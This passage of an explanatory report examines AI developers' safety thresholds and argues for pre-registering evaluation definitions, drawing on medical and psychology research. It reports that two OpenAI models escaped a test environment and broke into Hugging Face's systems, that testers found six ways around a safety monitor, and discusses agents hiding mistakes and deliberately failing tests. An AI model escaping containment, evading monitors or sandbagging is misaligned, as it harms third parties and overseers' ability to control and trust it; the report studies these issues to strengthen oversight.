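California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan's July article on the dispute mentioned no ruling. Gallagher says no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model's release, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion.

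OpenAI has since changed which document the law applies to. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it now names as the framework that California requires. The company still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but the new document contains neither the clause on misalignment safeguards nor the older promise to halt development at the Critical level. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex happened again, critics would find it harder to argue that the company had broken the law.

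Anthropic did something similar before the act took effect. Gallagher describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for each. Both companies therefore have a detailed voluntary policy and a less demanding one for legal compliance.

Google faced a related dispute in the same month as OpenAI's, over whether a model had improved enough to need new safety tests. Its framework calls for new tests after "a material increase in performance". An update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model still applied, then added that it had run more tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the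 updated Deep Think had already been running on that model.

### What "Critical" means

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Critics again questioned OpenAI's definitions, asking whether the models had reached Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

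A model with access to tools can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways, by finding flaws or by planning attacks. Almost every phrase in the definition leaves something to interpretation:

| Route | Phrase | What it leaves open | Met in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | "functional zero-day exploits" | Little: these are working attacks on previously unknown flaws | Yes |
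| Finding flaws | "of all severity levels" | Whether the model must find the gravest kinds of flaw | Unclear |
| Finding flaws | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and which ones are critical | Unclear |
| Finding flaws | "without human intervention" | Whether setting up the test counts as intervention | Apparently |
| Planning attacks | "end-to-end novel strategies" | How new a strategy must be | Arguable |
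| Planning attacks | "hardened targets" | How strong the defences must be | Arguable |
| Planning attacks | "given only a high level desired goal" | How specific the goal may be | Probably |

The last entry is "probably" because OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only within the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, nobody had told them to attack another company.

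Several critics thought the models had clearly reached the threshold. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports Johnston as saying that "a plain reading" put the models at the Critical level. Calvin thought that at least the unreleased model had met the criteria. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if the incident didn't cross it.

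Johnston also pointed out how OpenAI could disagree. The definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", so a model might have to show that it could find more severe flaws, such as ones that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI presumably meant that a model's exploits must range up to the most severe, although taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws.

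This loophole affects only the first route, because the second doesn't mention severity. To deny that the models were Critical, OpenAI would also have had to argue that the attack wasn't novel, that its target wasn't hardened or that the goal was too specific. It could have made each of these arguments, but accepting all of them would have left a threshold that few real attacks could meet.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the Critical level, and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. Sol was one of the two models in the incident. OpenAI didn't give a separate rating for the other, which it had described as more capable, or explain which part of the Critical definition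 Sol didn't meet.

The February dispute also resurfaced in a form that was harder for OpenAI to answer. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and OpenAI already rated Sol as High. Even under OpenAI's own reading of the rule, High cyber capability combined with long-range autonomy requires misalignment safeguards. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI did have some, but it later explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

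SB 53 was also of little help here because of how legislators had defined a "critical safety incident," which developers must report to the state within 15 days. KQED reported that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

### OpenAI rates Astra Critical

OpenAI then applied the same definition more strictly to a different model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in its post on the path to Astra's release that the model had reached the Critical level.

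OpenAI could have used the loopholes in the threshold's wording. Its published examples from expert testing were attacks on a browser and an operating system, and two systems are not obviously "many". OpenAI also summarised the threshold in a way that makes it easier to reach, leaving out "of all severity levels" and replacing "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". The post also gives the official wording, so the company wasn't hiding the difference.

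Outside pressure did come first:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role in the Hugging Face incident |
| 25 July | Fortune publishes the critics' argument that the models were Critical |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 7 August | OpenAI says Astra may be Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes a two-week training pause |
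| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |

The letter, released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of internal test that led to the incident. California's Attorney General, whose office enforces SB 53, did not sign it.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The company's own posts show a closer connection, since it wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks after the incident to secure its systems. The Astra rating is harder to attribute to pressure, because OpenAI said it based the rating on new test results from the days before the announcement. Criticism can't have raised the model's scores, but it may have made the company less willing to dispute what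 they meant.

### The cost of a precaution

Because of the Astra rating, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this kind, in addition to the two-week pause. It restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the monitored computing. It also planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, which reduced what it could sell. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons.

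OpenAI never said that it had completely halted Astra's development. In August it described the model as possibly Critical and paused only the work that didn't meet its new requirements. By the time it made the rating definite, it had also decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. So, going by its public statements, OpenAI was never in the situation its promise to halt was meant for, which was having a model it officially rated Critical without safeguards it considered sufficient. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document in mid-August.

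The burden a rating places on a company also depends on how good the safeguards have to be, which the company decides too. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI built a monitor to catch dangerous requests and answers. In a deliberately difficult test, about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms, which create work for reviewers and can inconvenience customers. Testers also found six ways around the monitor that each worked on all of their sample requests. OpenAI decided that these were not serious enough to delay the release, given its other safeguards.

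Anthropic had taken a similar precaution earlier, before California's act became law and without a public incident to prompt it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold that required these measures, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. OpenAI likewise rated GPT-5.3-Codex High before the Midas Project complained, so companies sometimes take precautions without outside pressure.

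In most of these cases, the company treated a threshold as reached when it already had the safeguards:

| Model and threshold | Date | Safeguards ready? | Treated as reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | May 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | February 2026 | No | No |
| Astra, Critical hacking | August 2026 | Partly | Possibly |
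| Astra, Critical hacking | September 2026 | Yes, in OpenAI's view | Yes |

One explanation is that companies are more willing to admit a danger when the admission won't delay them. Another is that they prepare safeguards because they expect to reach a threshold, as OpenAI instructs its staff to do in its framework. The August announcement is the best evidence against the first explanation, since OpenAI warned of the danger before it was ready and accepted a delay. Five decisions by two companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

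Holden Karnofsky, who helped write Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said in remarks quoted by Gallagher that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under the policy, some findings could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His remarks are evidence that the company had a motive to find that its models lacked these capabilities, but they don't show that this motive changed any verdict.

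Safeguards can also benefit a company. Reporting on OpenAI's request that California add rules to its AI safety law, Fortune (2026) quoted an argument that compliance costs could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier about burdening smaller companies.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

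## Fixing definitions before the test

If OpenAI had published its interpretation of its safety rule before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, critics would have had less reason to suspect the company of choosing a convenient one. Medical researchers have been asked to make this kind of advance commitment since about 2000, and psychologists since the 2010s, so there is some evidence on how well it works.

### Heart trials before and after registration

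A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, including deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of an artery. If the researchers see the data before deciding which of these counts as success, they can often find something that improved. To prevent this, researchers enter their main measure of success, called the primary outcome, in a public trial registry that records the date.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by a US government institute at more than $500,000 a year each. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 25 later trials were all registered before publication, and only two (8%) showed a benefit.

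Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been able to make that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the trials (48–56%) would have had a success to report, about the same share as before 2000.

However, registration reached all the trials at about the same time, so nobody can separate its effect from other changes around 2000. Routine care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the explanation that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They acknowledge that their design can't show cause.

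Registering a trial before publication is also a weaker condition than registering it before collecting data. According to the start dates Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so many probably registered after they had begun.

The evidence from cancer research is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. This may be because researchers registered early when they expected good results.

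### Outcome switching in medical journals

Researchers can also register one outcome and then report another, which is called outcome switching. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, looked for it in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The journals had endorsed guidelines under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare any changes. The team compared each trial with its earlier protocol or registry entry, and counted a switch as correct reporting if the authors had declared it.

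Even by that tolerant standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke the guidelines. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Some editors misunderstood the guidelines that their own journals had endorsed.

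These figures count departures from a plan, and not every departure is biased. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge the trial authors' motives or whether a switch misled anyone, but they cite a review of earlier research in which switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials checked for this. The registry made it possible to find switches, but checking each trial still took someone between one and seven hours.

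### Registration in psychology

Some psychology journals enforce the plan by publishing "registered reports". Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that researchers can then make only minor changes, which an editor must approve.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which could account for part of the gap.

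A parapsychology journal had tried something similar in the 1970s. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) reviewed 17 years of the journal's papers and found that 8.4% of the statistical tests in registered studies were significant, compared with 28.4% in unregistered studies. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% should be significant by chance.

Ordinary pre-registration, in which researchers post a plan that nobody has to approve, shows no such difference. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that weren't pre-registered. The share of positive results was almost identical, though the team had to identify hypotheses differently in the two groups, which could have hidden a difference. The pre-registered studies had larger samples,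 with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

| Comparison | What counts as positive | Not registered | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | Benefit on the primary outcome | 57% | 8% |
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports | Support for the first hypothesis | 96% | 44% |
| Wiseman and colleagues, registered reports | Significant statistical tests | 28.4% | 8.4% |
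| van den Akker and colleagues, ordinary pre-registration | Significant results | 68% | 69% |

The large differences all come from settings where a journal or funder had some control over the research. That fits Goldacre and colleagues' finding that authors kept switching outcomes at journals that had a rule but didn't enforce it.

AI safety tests differ from this research in two ways that matter for registration. First, doctors agree on what death means, so researchers running a heart trial only have to commit to an outcome, whereas a developer testing honesty also has to commit to a definition. Second, researchers usually hope to find an effect, while a developer testing for danger usually hopes to find nothing, which is easiest to do by running a small or half-hearted test.

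A developer therefore also has to commit to the size of the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the rate of harmful behaviour the test should be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. For example, a developer needs 299 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie from a model that lies in 1% of cases. A developer that registers this number can't stop after 50 clean results.

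### PREP-Eval

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. They divide an evaluation into six phases, with registration at the end of the third:

1. Set the goals, define the terms and decide what would count as success.
2. Choose the test methods, justify the choice and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan, then file everything so far in a repository that records the date.
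4. Run pilot tests, collect the data and document any changes.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and investigate anything unexpected.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan and file the final report alongside the original.

A developer testing a coding agent for deception would have to say in the first phase whether silence about skipped tests counts as deception. If it later dropped silence from the definition, it would have to disclose and explain the change in the final report. Carro and colleagues accept any deviation that the evaluator explains clearly.

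PREP-Eval allows a developer to keep its registration private, in which case outsiders may never see what changed. The protocol also doesn't cover how to decide from the results whether to release a model, so a developer could register its definition of deception without specifying how much deception is too much. Carro and colleagues designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams and doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory does to test a frontier model.

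### Declaring and defending assumptions

Under PREP-Eval, a developer must justify its methods, but nobody has the power to reject a bad justification. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose giving outsiders that power. Regulators would make developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and defend them to independent experts, and a developer that couldn't do so would have to stop development.

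One paper lists three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: that the developer has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous thing those tasks stand for, and that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. It lists seven more for forecasts about future models, for example that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

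The choice of definition affects the assumption about test tasks more than the others. OpenAI used command-line tasks as one of its indirect measures of long-range autonomy. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have had to argue that a model that does badly on its chosen tasks couldn't sustain a long cyberattack by some other route. Experts could have rejected that argument before the result mattered.

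Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify such assumptions for misuse by people, because testers can study what criminals would try. They don't see how anyone could currently justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find methods that no human would think of. Their rule would stop much of frontier development until testing improves. People who expect a catastrophe from autonomous AI will think this is the right result, but developers will probably object that nobody can meet the standard.

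Barnett and Thiergart want assumptions about high-risk systems to hold "with very high probability". This standard is demanding even for a developer with good evidence. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the ten assumptions, and the assumptions were independent, the chance that all ten held would be only about 60%.

### Trials with people

Some autonomy thresholds depend on how much more a company's staff achieve with AI, which requires a test of people as well as models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for studies that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system. It grades how far others can check a study:

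- At the lowest level, researchers disclose whether they registered a plan and shared their data.
- At the next level, they publish these materials.
- Above that, an independent party confirms that the registration was complete and dated before data collection.
- At the highest level, other researchers repeat the analysis or the study.

A trial like this could have given Anthropic better evidence than asking its staff to estimate their own productivity, but it would be hard to run. According to the guidelines, people in the group without AI may use it anyway, and the model may change during the study. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

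### Proving that the definition came first

A developer that writes a definition before a test may be unable to prove that it did so. PRML, a small open-source project started in 2026, addresses only this problem. Before a test, the developer records nine items in a file, including the dataset, the metric and the cut-off. Software turns the file into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and an independent service stamps the hash with the time. Afterwards, anyone can check whether the file is the original and whether the result met the cut-off.

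Registering a cut-off with PRML proves that it existed at a certain time, but not that it was sensible. As of August 2026, PRML also couldn't reliably link a file to a particular run of the test, so a developer could run the test first and register the cut-off afterwards. A developer could also register cut-offs of 5% and 10%, then reveal whichever one its model had met. To prevent that, outsiders would need a complete list of the developer's registrations.

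### Who has registered a definition

Pre-registration is rare in AI safety testing, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent." *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for documenting AI tests, includes questions about how a test's makers defined the property being measured and whether they published a dated plan before building the test. According to PRML's developer, *Evaluation Cards* examined 635 benchmarks and found no such plan for any of them. Five of PREP-Eval's six worked examples apply the protocol to studies that others had already finished, and the sixth is hypothetical.

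Most of the exceptions are academic. *Safety Under Scaffolding* itself registered 29 choices about its analysis. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how coding agents' behaviour drifts over long sessions, released 15 registration documents with hashes. Two were still drafts awaiting a signature, which outsiders can see only because the study published everything. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute also uses pre-registration.

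No frontier developer appears to have publicly registered a complete definition of honesty, deception, situational awareness or autonomy before testing a model for it, though some have fixed part of a definition in advance. xAI came closest. It published its test for lying and its 50% limit three months before it reported Grok 4.1's results, but it hadn't committed to a set of instructions for the model or to keeping the test unchanged. Google published its situational-awareness tests before it reported Gemini 3 Pro's results, but without a cut-off. Anthropic set a cut-off before surveying staff about Claude Opus 4.5, but outsiders had only the company's word that the cut-off came first.

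### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses the need to fix definitions before testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the version published in July 2025, a signatory must write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and, optionally, propensities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier, and record and explain later changes to the framework. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the signatory can define other criteria.

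Carro and colleagues add that the code requires state-of-the-art evaluations whose design draws on independent sources of information. However, the developer still writes the tiers and doesn't have to register the tasks and scoring rules that will determine a model's tier. It can therefore state its tiers in advance and decide most of their meaning later. OpenAI wrote its distinction between "basic" and "nuanced" situational awareness partly to satisfy this code.

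### A sample registration for long-range autonomy

A useful registration can be short. The one below takes its scoring method from an example protocol by METR, the evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, but its number of tasks and cut-off are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | If this version of the model has long-range autonomy, the company will apply its misalignment safeguards before staff use the model |
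| Definition | Completing computer tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more, from one instruction and with no further human help. The model doesn't have to choose its own goals |
| Main assumption | A model that can't do these tasks couldn't carry out a cyberattack lasting several days |
| Tasks | 70 tasks that an outside evaluator keeps secret, ten at each of seven levels, from a few minutes' work to a month's |
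| Effort | Staff first tune the model on separate practice tasks. The computing budget for each task is at least twice what a person's labour would cost |
| Score | The average success rates at the seven levels, added up and converted into hours |
| Cut-off | 8 hours |
| Ambiguous results | If the 95% confidence interval includes 8 hours, the evaluator runs every task again. If the combined interval still includes 8 hours after a correction for the second look, the model counts as autonomous |
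| Refusals and deliberate failures | Both count as successes |
| Amendments | Every change has a date and a reason, and the old version stays public. Once anyone has seen a result, a change can make the rule stricter for this model but can loosen it only for later ones |
| Reporting | The company lists any earlier trial runs and publishes the result whatever it is |

In the ARC Evals protocol, tasks at each level take about four times as long as those at the level below. Suppose the model always succeeds at the two easiest levels, and succeeds 90%, 70%, 50%, 20% and 0% of the time at the others. The seven success rates add up to 4.3. The score is 4 to the power of 4.3, which is 388 minutes, or about 6.5 hours.

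Without a rule for ambiguous results, the company could announce that its model was safely under the 8-hour limit. But with only ten tasks at each level, the true total might be anywhere from 4.0 to 4.6, which corresponds to 4.3 to 9.8 hours. Suppose a second round narrows the range to 4.1 to 4.5, or 4.9 to 8.5 hours. It still includes 8 hours, so under the rule the company has to apply the safeguards.

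The amendment rule covers mistakes in the test. If the evaluator finds that a bug made several tasks impossible, it can fix them and use the higher score. If the model solved a task only by exploiting a bug, the developer can publish a corrected score next to the registered one, but the registered score still determines which safeguards this model needs. This will sometimes be unfair to the developer, but otherwise the developer would decide which bugs matter when it already knows which corrections would help it.

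None of this shows that eight hours is the right cut-off. In 2024 METR defended only a very cautious figure, saying that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on a different set of tasks, so the leading public models are probably over eight hours already. A developer registering a cut-off today would know this and might choose 40 hours, but outsiders could at least object before the company had a finished model waiting for release.

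### Objections to registration

A developer may register a definition and later find it flawed. The tasks in Anthropic's first autonomy threshold, for instance, were placeholders that the company soon replaced. Registration needn't prevent such corrections. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts before producing any data. Their rules keep a flawed registration, unedited, as the record for the experiments it governed. Goldacre and colleagues disclosed that they had added two outcomes to their study after planning it.

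A bigger danger is that registration makes a poor definition look respectable. A developer could define deception in its registration as making false statements, follow the plan perfectly and report that its agent is not deceptive, even though the agent hides its mistakes by not mentioning them. Registration would show that the developer hadn't chosen the definition to fit the result, but someone would still have to object to the definition itself. The best time to do that is before the test, so the registration needs to be public by then.

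Private trial runs are harder to deal with. An AI developer can run many tests overnight and then register a definition under which its model has already passed, whereas a drug company can't secretly repeat a five-year trial. Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask for changes to the registered plan, because a developer that has already finished the test can't make them without running it again. Researchers can also disclose earlier runs, though this relies on their honesty. For one experiment, the registration for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how scoring rules affect model rankings, lists three training runs made before the plan was final and ten added afterwards.

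Researchers can avoid tailoring a test to its results by registering it for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its method on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered the data, settings, exclusion rules and types of model that would qualify, and it then tested six models that came out later. A developer could likewise register its definitions before training a model. It could still make a good guess at the results from the previous model's, but it couldn't check that guess before registering.

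Published tests can also leak into training data. A developer can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the questions, which lets outsiders confirm later that nobody changed them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep the questions under controlled access, which also stops the developer from practising on them.

A document no longer matches its original hash once part of it is removed to keep it secret. *ContextEcho* removed the author line from six of its 15 registration documents so that reviewers wouldn't know who had written them, and those six then failed the hash check. A developer with secret test questions should therefore hash them separately from the definition and cut-off, which it can publish in full.

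Finally, models may change faster than anyone can write protocols for them. Carro and colleagues say PREP-Eval doesn't suit evaluations with very short timelines, and a company hurrying to release a model may have such a timeline. But one registration can cover several models, as it did in the study of future models. METR also designed its 2024 score so that adding harder tasks shouldn't change a model's expected result, which lets the cut-off stay the same while the test grows.

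Test tasks go out of date, as Anthropic's automated tests had by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. A registration can specify in advance what happens then, for example that the model is treated as over the threshold until someone builds a harder test. METR warned in its protocol that developers could face intense pressure to design replacement tests that give the result they want. It recommended that independent experts examine any new test.

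### Reporting several definitions

A developer could publish results under several definitions instead of committing to one. This would be informative because the choice can change which model ranks first. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested models for sycophancy using the same questions in two formats. GPT-5.2 scored highest when the questions were multiple-choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when models answered in their own words. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have claimed first place by reporting only the format that favored its model.

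Several results still don't add up to a decision unless someone says how to combine them. Suppose, as before, that an honest model has a 90% chance of passing under each of five independent definitions and a dishonest one has a 30% chance:

| Rule for passing | Honest model passes | Dishonest model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One definition, fixed in advance | 90% | 30% |
| Any one of the five | Almost 100% | 83% |
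| At least three of the five | 99% | 16% |
| All five | 59% | 0.2% |

Requiring a model to pass three of five definitions clears more honest models and fewer dishonest ones than relying on one definition, though the advantage shrinks if the definitions tend to agree. Requiring all five catches nearly every dishonest model but fails about two in five honest ones. The developer would need to register the combining rule in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results would restore most of the freedom that publishing the results had taken away. A developer could also fill the list with easy definitions.

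### Letting outsiders define the property

An outside evaluator with no model to release has less reason to choose a convenient definition. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that better methods cannot resolve a developer's conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should judge whether a test is good enough to support the claim. If every developer had to use the same outside definition, their results would also be comparable.

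Having outsiders choose the definition also has drawbacks. They often depend on the developer for access to the model, and may hesitate to choose a definition that would lead the developer to withdraw it. They also know less than the company's staff about how people use the model. A single definition for the whole industry would give every developer the same target to train towards, and any gap in it would affect the tests of every model.

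The medical journals were independent of the researchers and had endorsed the rules, yet most of the trials they published broke those rules, and some journals refused to print corrections. Independence is useful only if the outsider checks the results and can act on violations. An AI evaluator might need the right to publish without the developer's permission, which METR didn't have when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6.

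### Safeguards unless the developer rules out the danger

A regulator or a company's own framework could also require safeguards for every model above a certain level of general ability, unless the developer shows that a particular danger is absent. OpenAI took roughly this approach to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's framework applied it to autonomy from 2024 until early 2026. Safeguards can then be put in place before people agree on exactly what autonomy is.

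The main drawback is unnecessary safeguards on harmless models. OpenAI estimated, for example, that its new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the monitored computing. That expense seems justified for a serious danger, but less clearly so for minor dishonesty, such as a chatbot's flattery. The drawback is far greater in Barnett and Thiergart's version, which would stop development altogether.

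The approach also suits abilities better than tendencies. A developer might rule out long-range autonomy by showing that a model fails at much easier tasks. But it can't show that a model never lies, so it would have to show that the model lies less often than some limit, using tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a reason to define terms precisely. A vague definition benefits the developer if an unclear result lets a model through, but if an unclear result triggers safeguards, the developer needs a precise definition because it can't rule out something that nobody can measure. It would still prefer an easy test to a hard one, so someone would have to fix the tasks and the cut-off before the developer knew how its model would score.
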